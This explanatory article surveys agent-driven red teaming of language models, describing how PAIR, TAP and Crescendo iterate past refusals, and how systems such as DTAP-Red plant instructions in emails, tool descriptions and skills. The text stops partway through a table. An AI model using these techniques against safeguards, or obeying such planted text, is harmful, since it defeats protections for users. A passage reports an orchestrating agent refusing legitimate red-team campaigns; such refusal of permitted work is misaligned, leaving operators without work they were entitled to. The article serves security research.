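# Red teaming frontier AI models with autonomous agents: human direction, success rates and real vulnerabilities

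## How an agent-driven red-teaming campaign works

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to learn how it fails before somebody else does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for staged attacks that expose a system's weaknesses. With language models, it usually means getting the model to behave undesirably by talking to it. *STAR* (2024) uses a broader definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers any structured probing of AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts red teaming, in which testers can tailor their inputs to the system,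 with benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model.

In agent-driven red teaming, an AI agent does most of that fitting. The agent is a language model that can call tools and run code over many steps. It plans and runs the attacks, and software scores the results.

A jailbreak comes from the user, who tries to talk the model out of its restrictions, while a prompt injection comes from a third party, who puts the attack in content the model reads while doing its work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) on Microsoft's red team, gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant fails to distinguish them from ordinary data and shows the user a malicious link.

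People disagree about what "prompt injection" means. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term, complains that people use it when they mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer, so a user can inject too (*Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). In a note on *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, he objects that it classes jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Dividing attacks by who the attacker is works better for planning a campaign, because it establishes where the hostile text may appear.

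### From goal to finding

Suppose an online bookshop runs a chat assistant on a commercial language model and instructs it never to give away an ending. An engineer at the shop wants to know whether a customer can get the assistant to name the murderer in a certain detective novel. She is the *operator*, the person who commissions the campaign and reads its results. The behaviour she hopes to provoke is the *goal*. She describes it in a sentence or two, adding that the attacker is an ordinary customer who can use only the chat window, and that the attack succeeds only if the assistant correctly names the murderer. Together, these details form the *threat model*, a description of what the attacker controls, what the attacker wants and what counts as success.

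The *orchestrating agent* turns her sentences into a plan. It has a library of *attack methods* and *transforms*. An attack method is a procedure for searching for inputs that achieve a goal, and a transform rewrites a prompt in a fixed way, such as by translating it or adding a persona. For the bookshop, the agent might pick a method that escalates over several turns, add a translation into Welsh, allow eight turns per conversation and write marking instructions for the judge. An *attacker model*, which may be the same model as the agent, writes the messages. The *target* is the whole assistant: the model, the shop's instructions and any filter the shop has installed.

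The *judge*, here another language model, scores each reply between 0 and 1. A hint about somebody who works outdoors might earn 0.3, and the gardener's name 1.0. One message with its reply is a *trial*, and the whole conversation, up to success or the turn limit, is an *attack run*. When a score crosses the threshold, the run ends and the software records a *finding*, typically with the transcript, the method, the score and a severity label. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes much the same sequence as the common pattern of recent systems, plus a step in which the agent maps its findings to compliance frameworks.

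If the agent makes ten runs, with sixty trials in all, and three runs end in success, the *attack success rate* (ASR) is 5% of trials, 30% of attack runs or 100% of goals, so the figure means little without its unit. If in one of those three runs the assistant wrongly named the butler, and the judge, whose instructions did not include the answer, gave full marks, that success is a *scored artefact*, because it comes from the judge's error and the assistant revealed nothing.

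### How the attacks search

Three attack methods recur across campaigns. All of them work when the attacker can only send the model messages and read its replies.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) is the simplest. In the version that Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) published in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge marks the exchange as a jailbreak or not. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the mark, writes an assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The target has no memory of earlier prompts, while the attacker model keeps the full history. In the bookshop example, a blunt question might fail and the next attempt might pose as a proofreader checking the final chapter. Chao and colleagues found that many short streams of attempts worked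 better than a few long ones, and settled on 30 parallel streams of at most three attempts each, or up to 90 queries per goal. Because a successful jailbreak ends the run, every mark the attacker model receives is a no, and it can judge which failure came closest only from the wording of the replies.

In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tree of Attacks*, an attacker model writes four variants of each current prompt. An evaluator model discards off-topic variants before they are sent to the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as success and ends the run. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts go to the next round, for at most ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) classes this as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each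 depth. PAIR is the special case with one variant and no pruning. Mehrotra and colleagues tested what each part adds, using 50 harmful requests as goals and GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of goals with an average of 22.5 queries. With one variant per prompt it succeeded on 48%, even though they repeated the procedure 40 times and counted any success. Without the off-topic filter it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries, which they attribute to off-topic prompts, since these can fill all ten places and displace relevant ones.

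*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that works inside a single conversation. It opens with an innocuous question, and each later message builds on something in the target's last reply, so that the target's own text moves the conversation towards the goal. The paper examines why this works on Llama 2 70B, using three steps to reach a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word. Judging by the probability that the reply would open with "Sure", the last request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier steps, 17.3% without the first step, and less than 1% when the request named the word instead of referring back to it. In the automated version, one judge reports whether the reply achieves the goal and to what percentage, a second checks the first one's reasoning, and both results go back to the attacker model. Another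 judge looks only for refusals. When it detects one, the software deletes the last question from the target's conversation, keeps it in the attacker model's log and tries a different wording, up to ten times in a conversation of at most ten rounds.

The judge's score guides the search as well as measuring the outcome. It determines when a PAIR run ends, which ten prompts TAP uses to generate up to forty more, and what Crescendo's attacker model is told about its progress. A wrong score can therefore misdirect the search as well as distort the count of successes. In TAP, for example, an undeserved 9 keeps a useless prompt at the expense of a better one. Different judges can do the two jobs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the judge that helps construct the attack and the judge that scores the outcome. Mehrotra and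 colleagues used GPT-4 for both and also graded the responses by hand.

Studies can also run the same method with different settings, so two ASRs for Crescendo can come from attacks that allowed quite different numbers of retries. *PsychoPass* (2026) ran Crescendo with eight turns, two backtracks and a success threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used the same software but allowed ten turns and ten backtracks, and its scoring model's judgments did not always match the researchers' definition of success.

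### From crowdworkers to agents

At first, people did all of this work. In the largest early effort, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the success of their own attack from 0 to 4. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.

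Seven months earlier, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had automated both roles. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 replies as offensive. To get harder questions, the researchers showed the attacker model examples that had worked, or trained it on them. PAIR instead gave the attacker feedback during the attack, so an off-the-shelf model could adapt to a target without further training.

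By 2024 there were plenty of published attacks, but much of the code ran only in the setting its authors had built it for. Toolkits addressed that. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled theirs on Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing what comes back. garak sends prompts and analyses the responses. PyRIT, which Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe in *PyRIT*, started as a set of one-off scripts at Microsoft and grew to include PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. The two toolkits divide the work in similar ways under different names:

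| Role | PyRIT's name | garak's name |
|---|---|---|
| Target | target | generator |
| Attack method | orchestrator | probe |
| Transform | converter | buff |
| Judge | scorer | detector |
| Choice of what to run | the operator's own code | the run configuration |

A PyRIT "orchestrator" is a program that follows a set procedure, not an orchestrating agent. People still had much to do in Lopez Munoz and colleagues' own demonstration, in which GPT-4o, as the attacker model, extracted the passwords for the first four levels of Gandalf, a public game where a chatbot guards a password. The engineers had already built a connection to the game and a scorer to recognise a password, and had written an objective that included advice on which tricks to try.

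In the newest layer, an agent rather than the operator chooses what to run. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) call the older approach library-centred because the operator has to adapt to the software. Their agent, built at the security firm Dreadnode, assembles attacks from a goal stated in plain language. Dheekonda had earlier helped create PyRIT.

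### Whether a failure exists, and how often it occurs

One verified transcript is enough for the bookshop's engineer to know that the ending can leak. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It needs no sampling plan, and it doesn't matter how long or contorted the search was. But she can learn very little from the transcript about how often the ending will leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues note from their own operations that a team that has found a prompt that elicits a harmful response may still not know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to do so again. Repeating the prompt helps the team estimate this. When Bullwinkel's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

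However, repeating one prompt gives the rate for that prompt only, and the rate across many prompts depends on who wrote them. Perez and colleagues' chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of questions when the attacker model simply listed questions to ask someone. When they trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had found one weak spot and kept using it. Each rate applies only to the set of questions used, so a failure rate needs a stated population. Chouldechova and colleagues propose stating it in a "probabilistic threat model", which specifies exact criteria for success, the distribution the goals are drawn from, and the constraints on the attacker.

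Perez and colleagues count a search that finds nothing as evidence of low risk, but only for the kind of inputs they tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a lack of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

The same attacks can be used both to find vulnerabilities and to estimate how often attacks succeed, if the campaign is designed for both. Ganguli and colleagues collected examples of harm and also compared models. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The comparison was possible because they assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. An orchestrating agent usually works without these controls. It can drop methods that fail and repeat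 those that succeed, which helps it find a vulnerability but makes its success rate a poor estimate. If the agent in the bookshop example had spent all ten runs on whichever method worked best, the reported ASR would probably have risen even though the assistant had not changed.

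## What human direction consists of

The bookshop's engineer wrote only a few sentences, but they set the goal and the threat model. Other people had already made further decisions when they wrote the library of attack methods. Splitting the direction into separate decisions and identifying who made each one helps show how much human direction a campaign had.

### Nine decisions

A campaign starts from a *harm area*, such as leaked secrets or advice on weapons, and needs specific, carefully worded *goals* within it. Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*, a guide for people using the firm's agent, gives "be unsafe" as an example of a bad goal, because no judge could decide whether a reply achieved it. The guide's own goal, as written, is to get code that breaks the passwords on a login page, but Dreadnode counts a reply as a success when it contains a keylogger, a program that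 records what somebody types. These are different programs, so a judge that took the goal literally could mark the same replies as failures.

The *threat model and access* establish what the attacker controls and how the campaign reaches the target. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives them lockpicks, while one worried about con artists gives them personnel files, and either choice leaves the other danger untested. People make this decision even for highly automated attackers, as in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), where each training environment has a preset threat model. This step also includes naming the target, which can be done incorrectly. Dreadnode's *Case Study* presents a session as a test of Meta's Llama Scout, but the target in both the operator's instruction and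 the agent's log is Llama 3.3 70B.

Three more decisions concern the attacks. The *catalogue* is the set of available methods and transforms. The *choice of method* is which of those methods to use for a particular target and goal, and the *parameters* are details such as the attacker model, the transforms and the number of turns. Whoever builds the catalogue has already ruled out some attackers. CSET, which surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, argues that every tool has a built-in threat model. For example, a tool that plants hidden instructions to make an office assistant leak data is a poor test of whether the assistant might destroy infrastructure on its own.

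The *success criterion* determines which replies count as successes, and small differences in it can greatly change the success rate. In the guide's sample campaign, the agent ran one goal in five variants, one plain and four with different transforms. The best score was 0.8 in three variants, 0.9 in another and 0.1 in the last. Dreadnode reports a success rate of 80%, or four variants out of five. Sample code in an earlier Dreadnode guide counted only scores above 0.8, which would make the success rate 20%.

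The *stopping rule* is also easy to misread. The operator in the sample campaign asked for five iterations, but the agent made 70 trials on the failed variant alone, because one iteration of TAP can send many prompts. That variant had put the request into a cipher. Dreadnode advises treating such a failure as inconclusive, since the target may not have understood the request. Making that judgment is part of the last decision, *interpretation*, which means deciding which results reflect a weakness, how serious it is and what to do about it.

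*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and finds thirteen dimensions along which the instructions vary. The nine decisions listed above cover most of them. For instance, rules about forbidden actions belong to the threat model, and time limits and query budgets belong to the stopping rule. The main exceptions, such as pay and whether people work at the same time, concern how a human team is run.

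*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a single scale with five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can monitor the agent and press an emergency stop but has no other way to take part. However, one person can hold several of these roles in the same campaign. No single level describes an engineer who dictates the attack method and then leaves the agent alone for three hours, because the engineer tightly controls one decision and gives up control of others.

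### What "from the objective alone" means

An agent works *from the objective alone* when it chooses the methods and their parameters, and decides when to stop within a spending limit. People set that limit, along with the harm area, goals, threat model, access and success criterion. They may also supply the catalogue of methods beforehand. People remain responsible for the final interpretation, although the agent may draft it.

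An instruction that names a method does not meet this definition, however casually it is worded. Neither does a program that runs every method in a fixed order, because it leaves the agent nothing to choose. People set the success criterion because an agent could otherwise raise its success rate by loosening the criterion. The agent may still pick a judge and write the judge's marking instructions, provided that they apply the operator's criterion. The bookshop agent's marking instructions did not apply the operator's criterion, because they omitted the murderer's name.

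The definition covers both agents given a catalogue of attacks and agents that must devise their own, which is harder. Anyone who claims that an agent worked from the objective alone should therefore also say what catalogue, if any, it had.

### Who decided what in Dreadnode's campaigns

The agent described by Dheekonda and colleagues shows that the definition can be hard to apply. The operator types requests into a terminal. A language model interprets them, writes a Python script that combines attack methods, transforms and scorers, runs the script and uploads the results to Dreadnode's platform. When the agent was described in May 2026, the agent's catalogue held more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. According to Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*, it has since grown to more than 100 methods, 600 transforms and 140 scorers, along with over 260 ready-made goals.

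Dheekonda and colleagues illustrate the workflow with an instruction to run TAP against Claude Opus 4.6, with one stated goal and five iterations. They list selecting TAP as the first of four steps that the agent performs autonomously, although the operator had already selected it. The operators' guide has the same inconsistency. Dreadnode tells the operator to state the target, goal, attack family and budget, then a few lines later credits the agent with picking the attack. In the log, the agent turns the request into a one-line command that repeats the operator's four choices.

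Dheekonda and colleagues claim more autonomy for the agent in the paper's larger case study, with 68 goals against Llama Scout. They say that the agent selected the attack methods, transforms and scorers itself, and that nobody specified attack parameters by hand. The table compares the two campaigns.

| Decision | Sample TAP instruction | Llama Scout case study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm area | Operator | Researchers |
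| Goals | Operator wrote one | Researchers used sets that Dreadnode had prepared |
| Threat model and access | Operator named the target; TAP assumes an attacker who can only send messages | Researchers named the target; the methods assume the same kind of attacker |
| Catalogue | Dreadnode's developers | Dreadnode's developers |
| Choice of method | Operator | Agent, by the researchers' account |
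| Parameters | Operator set the iterations; agent configured the rest | Agent chose the transforms; researchers apparently chose the attacker model |
| Success criterion | Operator worded the goal; agent set up the judge | Prepared goals; agent chose the scorers |
| Stopping rule | Operator capped the iterations | Agent or software defaults |
| Interpretation | Software assigned severity; operator could overrule it | Software assigned severity; operator could overrule it |

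The sample instruction clearly does not meet the definition. The case study would come close to meeting it if the researchers' account is accurate, but other details complicate that account. According to the caption of a picture of the session, the operator "described the attack in natural language" and the agent then generated a TAP workflow. The operator may well have named the attack in that description.

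The entry for the attacker model comes from Dheekonda's interview with Help Net Security. He said the orchestrating agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate campaign because its underlying model classifies the operator's objective as harmful. For that reason, the case study used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker model and judge. Choosing a model that will do the work is a human decision that doesn't appear in the plain-language instructions, and it can determine which harm areas the campaign covers.

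### Whether following written rules counts as choosing

An operator who doesn't know which method to use can ask the agent. In the examples Dheekonda and colleagues give, it recommends TAP or PAIR for an unfamiliar target, Crescendo or another multi-turn method for a target that resists single-turn attacks, and a specialised method for reasoning models. They say these recommendations are based on the empirical characteristics of each method, not on generic heuristics. But Dreadnode's *Attacks Reference* has much the same advice in lookup tables, and in the log in the operators' guide, the agent loads something called "attack-selection-guide" before it generates the attack.

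An earlier Dreadnode guide gave the agent even less choice. In its sample system prompt, Dreadnode instructed the agent to try TAP first, then a graph-based method called GOAT if it got stuck, then Crescendo if the target was defensive. The case study used TAP, Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, a graph-based method related to TAP. The resemblance makes it harder to credit the case study's agent with choosing three methods from more than 45, though it doesn't prove that the agent had a similar prompt.

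If the rule is to use Crescendo when single-turn attacks fail, a programmer could code it in a few lines, and the choice would belong to whoever wrote the rule. Human experts also follow rules of thumb but still make choices, so whether the agent is choosing depends on how much its rules leave open. Someone must still decide, for example, whether single-turn attacks have failed after five refusals or only after fifty. In one of Dheekonda and colleagues' sample requests, the operator makes that judgement, telling the agent that the target resisted single-turn attacks and that it should try multi-turn escalation, so the agent only has to find a suitable method.

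Rules can also conflict. Dreadnode recommends Crescendo for targets that resist single-turn attacks, but it recommends two other methods when the operator is limited to about 50 queries and introduces Crescendo only at about 500. When a target resists single-turn attacks and the limit is 50 queries, an agent is choosing a method only if it weighs the two recommendations against each other, rather than looking up the answer in a single row.

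One way to tell the difference would be to compare the agent with a script that follows the tables mechanically, using the same catalogue and budget. If the script did as well, the agent's contribution would be convenience. A comparison with human experts would test whether the agent's selections are any good, but Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they made no formal comparison of this kind. They also list misread objectives and poor strategy choices among the agent's practical risks, although the operator can redirect it at any step. Their case study is good evidence that the agent can assemble and run a campaign, but weak evidence that it can pick the right attacks.

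### "No code, therefore little direction"

Dheekonda and colleagues stress that nobody wrote any code for the case study. It is tempting to infer that the campaign needed little human direction. They don't draw this conclusion themselves; they write that the agent changes where people apply their judgement and does not replace it. The inference needs three premises:

1. The operator wrote no code.
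2. Operators direct a campaign by writing code.
3. Whatever the operator did not decide, the agent decided.

The operator very likely wrote no code, but still directed the campaign. Dreadnode prints the sample campaign as an English request, a one-line command and a short Python script, and says that all three produce identical findings. Every version specifies the method, target, goal and iteration limit, so an operator who types English directs the campaign as much as one who types Python.

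The third premise leaves out the developers, who built the catalogue, wrote the selection advice, prepared the goals and set the severity thresholds before the operator typed anything. Dreadnode also advises people who build such agents to keep refining the system prompt based on how the agent behaves, because the prompt strongly affects the quality of its strategy. An agent that looks independent may therefore have had weeks of human correction.

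The absence of code does show that the operator needed less programming skill, and probably less time. Dheekonda and colleagues say the case study took about three hours, which they cite to support their claim that the agent compresses weeks of work into hours. But they did not time a comparable campaign run by hand, so they can only guess how much time the agent saved.

The usual reply to the no-code argument is that human judgement shifts to setting the goals and interpreting the results. Feffer and colleagues provide the best evidence for the claim about goals. They took five instruction texts from real red-teaming exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three harm areas at three levels of detail. The same attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 resulting texts and refined them with PAIR. The researchers sent the prompts to five open-weight targets, and 20,812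 of the 22,500 attacks gave usable results. They estimate that changing the harm area typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target.

The level of detail in the instructions also affected the success rate, but not in a consistent direction. With the largest target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only physical harm, and 5.3% when they named a particular poison. Feffer and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals triggered by explicit mention of a severe harm. Broad instructions may also let the attacker model pick easier requests. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across all five targets. An operator who rewords a goal may therefore change the success rate without learning anything new about the target.

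The comparison between 1.24 and 1.31 is less reliable than it looks because it rests on three harm areas and five targets, all with open weights. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a proprietary frontier model, success rates were consistently lower, so the choice of target might well matter more across a wider mix of targets. Their broader claim that automation doesn't remove people from the process is better supported, at least for their own set-up, where a language model rewrote the texts but people chose the harm areas, the levels of detail and the original texts.

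But people can also let the agent choose the goal. Dreadnode's *Quickstart* includes a request to test a model for leaks of its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, and the agent responds by selecting the goal, the attack and the scorers. The operator only names a harm area and receives the results. With ready-made goals, Dreadnode's developers have already made the choice. They wrote the goals for general use, so a bank and a games company that run the same set will test the same behaviours, even if their risks differ.

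Interpreting results is harder to delegate safely because, as Dheekonda and colleagues warn, automated judges can exaggerate severity or misclassify a reply. Their platform lets the operator correct a finding and then recalculates the totals. In the single-goal walkthrough, Dreadnode gives the example of an operator downgrading a "jailbreak" to "partial" because the target's disclaimer seemed sufficient. Help Net Security concludes that the valuable skill becomes triage, deciding which of several hundred findings reflect a real risk where the product is in use.

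Triaging the case study's 573 findings at one minute each would take nine and a half hours, about three times as long as the campaign. An operator who skips that work has to rely on the severity thresholds to interpret the findings, and Dreadnode's developers set those thresholds without knowing anything about the product under test.

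## Choosing among known attacks

Dheekonda and colleagues did not test whether their agent chose attacks better than a simple script would. Two earlier groups ran comparable tests by removing or replacing the step that chose attacks in their own systems and measuring the difference.

### From a harm area to a chosen attack

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, describe a system that can start from nothing more than the name of a harm area, such as "hate speech". It works in five steps:

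1. A language model splits the harm area into components, such as coded language, and pairs each one with situations where it might arise and the harmful outcome to look for.
2. A generator writes test cases, each of which is a goal with an opening prompt.
3. A "strategy designer", also a language model, reads the test case and a memory of past results, picks an attack from the catalogue and gives its reasons.
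4. The software applies the attack to the prompt and sends the result to the target. A judge compares the reply with the harmful outcome from step 1, and a second check catches prompts that have drifted away from the harm area.
5. After a failure, the designer can apply another attack on top of the first. The generator rewrites or replaces prompts that keep failing.

The memory stores past test cases along with the attacks chosen for them. It also keeps running statistics on how often each attack succeeds, how many queries it takes and how often the designer has used it. A separate record tracks what the designer has already tried on the current test case. When a new test case arrives, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the past cases with the most similar embeddings. In the bookshop example, the designer might see that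 translation had failed on nine earlier requests for an ending while a proofreader persona had worked on four, and so start with the persona.

The catalogue held twelve attacks. People wrote four, including PAIR, and a second agent coded the other eight from published research or its own ideas. Zhou and colleagues left out TAP because it cost too much to run.

An agent that starts from a harm area has more freedom than one given only an objective, because it also writes the goals and decides what counts as harm. But Zhou and colleagues used judges from existing benchmarks to score AutoRedTeamer's results. They ran the system on 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 90% of its test cases, compared with 21% for a fixed set of human-curated prompts for the same categories. This gap is weak evidence about the choice of attacks, since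 the prompts were different and only AutoRedTeamer could refine its prompts after a failure.

### What a selector has to beat

To test the choice of attacks alone, Zhou and colleagues skipped the first two steps and used 240 ready-made requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful behaviours. Against GPT-4o, the full system succeeded on 69% of requests. It succeeded on 43% without the memory and on 12% when random choices replaced the designer's. The full system also needed the fewest language-model calls per request, with 16 compared to 24 without the memory and 20 with random choices. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selecting attacks requires a language model's prior knowledge and reasoning.

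But random selection is easy to beat. On the same requests, PAIR alone succeeded on 53%, ArtPrompt, which hides key words in pictures made of text characters, on 39%, and a single jailbreak template by an expert known as Pliny on 37%. Each of these succeeded at least three times as often as random selection, perhaps because random selection often combines attacks that interfere with each other. PAIR alone also succeeded more often than the agent without its memory.

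A selector should therefore also beat the best single attack in the catalogue, because an operator can apply that attack to every goal without a selector. Ideally, it would nearly match the result of running every attack on every goal, while running far fewer attacks.

*JailbreakSkill* (2026) indicates how much a selector could raise the success rate. It tests 16 ways of rewriting a request on several targets, with one query per rewrite. The best single rewrite, identified after the fact, worked on 54.0% of requests, and at least one of the 16 worked on 72.6%. A perfect selector limited to one attempt per request would therefore gain 18.6 percentage points over the best fixed choice. Some of that gain is luck, since 16 attempts would succeed more often than one even if all the rewrites were equally good. Still, the best rewrite depended heavily on the target, and an operator facing a new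 target doesn't know which rewrite is best. Even a selector that only matched the 54.0% would save the operator from testing all 16.

Another result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that the agent's main achievement was to find a good combination of attacks, and that matching attacks to individual requests added little. They took the ten most successful combinations from the agent's memory and ran each one on the HarmBench requests, with Llama 3.1 70B as the target. The best combination, Pliny's template with ArtPrompt, succeeded on 83%. The full agent, which chose afresh for each request, succeeded on 82% (or 86%, according to another passage in the paper). The comparison slightly favors the fixed pair, because it was the best of ten on the same requests. Finding a good combination is still useful, because twelve attacks make 66 possible pairs and testing them all would be expensive. An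 operator could let the agent explore on a sample of goals and then run the best combination on the rest.

Choosing among attacks may matter more when the target is hard to attack. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of requests, twice the rate of Pliny's template, the best of the simpler attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested the fixed combinations only on Llama, so they can't be compared with the agent on Claude. Against GPT-4o, a rival system called AutoDAN-Turbo outperformed AutoRedTeamer with a success rate of 76%, although it had used 60,000 queries to develop its strategies beforehand.

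More recent results also suggest that a cheap fixed attack can be competitive. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), PAP was the cheapest attack in the study and the most effective against the newest target, Fable 5.1. PAP rewrites a request persuasively and makes no further refinements. TAP can search for many rounds, but 364 of its 670 successes against Fable 5.1 came at the first step.

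### Five attacks in a row

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared its red-teaming agent with a sequence of fixed attacks. Both targeted code agents, which write programs and run them. In the main experiment, a script rather than a language model determined success by checking what had happened on a test machine, for instance whether a sensitive file had disappeared.

The orchestrating agent, GPT-4o-mini, received a risk scenario, a test prompt and up to three past successes from its memory. The software ranked past successes by adding two similarity scores, one for the scenario and one for the description of the risk, and subtracting 0.02 for each step the earlier attack had taken. This favoured short attacks on similar problems. The agent could then send a prompt to the target or call one of five tools. Four were published jailbreak algorithms, and the fifth suggested different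 code for the same operation. The system prompt set part of the strategy in advance, with instructions to try the original test prompt first and to call a tool after each failure.

RedCodeAgent succeeded on 72.5% of 810 test cases against a target called OpenCodeInterpreter. The unmodified prompts succeeded on 55.5%, and each of the four jailbreak algorithms, used alone, did slightly or much worse than the unmodified prompts. Guo and colleagues explain that a code agent has to write a working program as well as agree to the request, and a jailbreak can get the agent to agree but garble the task.

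For the sequence, Guo and colleagues counted a test case as a success if the plain prompt or any of the four algorithms worked:

| Attacks included | Share of test cases that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.2% |
| + GCG | 62.5% |
| + AmpleGCG | 64.0% |
| + AdvPrompter | 66.8% |
| + AutoDAN | 68.6% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.5% |

If the sequence stopped at the first success, it took an average of 150 seconds per test case, compared with 121 for the agent. The agent's success rate was also about four percentage points higher. That lead is not large, since with 810 test cases each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

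That lead is also hard to attribute to better choices, because the agent could reword prompts, use the code-substitution tool and read an explanation of each failure, while the fixed sequence could not. With only GCG and code substitution, the agent succeeded on 70.3% of test cases, more than the sequence did with all five attacks. The agent's memory does appear to help. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the test cases and switched the memory off, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 61.2%, well below the sequence's rate, so an agent that doesn't learn during the campaign may do worse than a simple script.

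Adding tools beyond the first five didn't help. The agent succeeded on 71.8% of test cases with seven tools and 69.0% with eight. These drops could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect an agent to do better with a hundred methods than with a few good ones.

Guo and colleagues also ran the agent with three different models. It succeeded on 58.0% of test cases with Llama 3.3 70B, 72.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 74.1% with GPT-4o. They conclude that a stronger model makes a better red teamer. But 35.9% of Llama's tool calls failed because it formatted the arguments wrongly, while the other two models made almost no such errors. Llama may have chosen sensible tools but failed to operate them. The two GPT models differed by only 1.6 points, so the experiment supports the need for reliable tool use more strongly than the need for better strategy.

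### Choosing where to attack

An attacker targeting an assistant that reads email and makes payments has to choose where to place the attack as well as which method to use. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and an orchestrating agent called DTAP-Red to attack assistants that use them. DTAP-Red has a catalogue of over 200 attack strategies and can place hostile text in the user's prompt, in a tool's description, in a "skill" (a set of instructions the assistant loads for a particular job) or in data such as an email, or combine several of these.

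DTAP-Red receives a goal and a judge, which is a program that inspects the simulated service after an attack, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. It retrieves past successes and common failures from its memory, then chooses an attack using an epsilon-greedy policy, which means it usually picks the option that has worked best so far but tries another with probability epsilon. It explores more at the start and relies more on experience later.

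When an attempt fails, a second judge reads the record of the target's actions to diagnose why. If the target never opened the poisoned email, DTAP-Red might move the malicious instruction to a tool description. If the target read the email and rejected the instruction, DTAP-Red might leave it in the email but disguise it better. PAIR's attacker model has to guess why an attack failed from the target's replies.

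DTAP-Red had at most ten iterations to find each attack. Chen and colleagues kept the attacks that worked against an agent running GPT-5.1 and replayed them on eight other assistants. When the attacker was a third party, such as the sender of an email, the attacks succeeded on 17.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the assistant. Almost all the assistants refused the same goals when given them as plain requests. These results don't show how much of the attacks' success came from choosing them well and how much came from skilful wording or repeated attempts.

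The best place to insert an attack seems to depend on the target. In the same replays, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded on 63.4% of tasks against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent framework, but on only 21.1% against GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw framework. An operator who found that tool descriptions were the first assistant's weak spot, and so tried them first on the second, would have started in the wrong place.

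DTAP-Red chooses its attacks without human help, but it depends on a great deal of human work. Specialists collected the relevant policies, wrote the goals and judges by hand, and reviewed the attacks that went into the final benchmark. Chen and colleagues estimate that the project took about 16,000 hours of work by 17 people over 20 months.

### Plans from experts and plans from the agent

An operator could also give the agent a plan and leave it to carry out the steps. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, measured how much such a plan helps, although their targets were computer networks and not AI models. The agent started with control of one machine in a simulated company network and had to reach a protected file elsewhere. They compared three modes:

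- **Expert plan:** the agent received a fixed list of tasks, each with a test for completion.
- **Own plan:** the agent wrote its own list of tasks and tests before it started.
- **Full autonomy:** the agent received only the objective and a description of its starting point, and had to survey the network for itself.

The table gives the number of tasks completed out of the number planned.

| Network | Model | Expert plan | Own plan | Full autonomy |
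|---|---|---|---|---|
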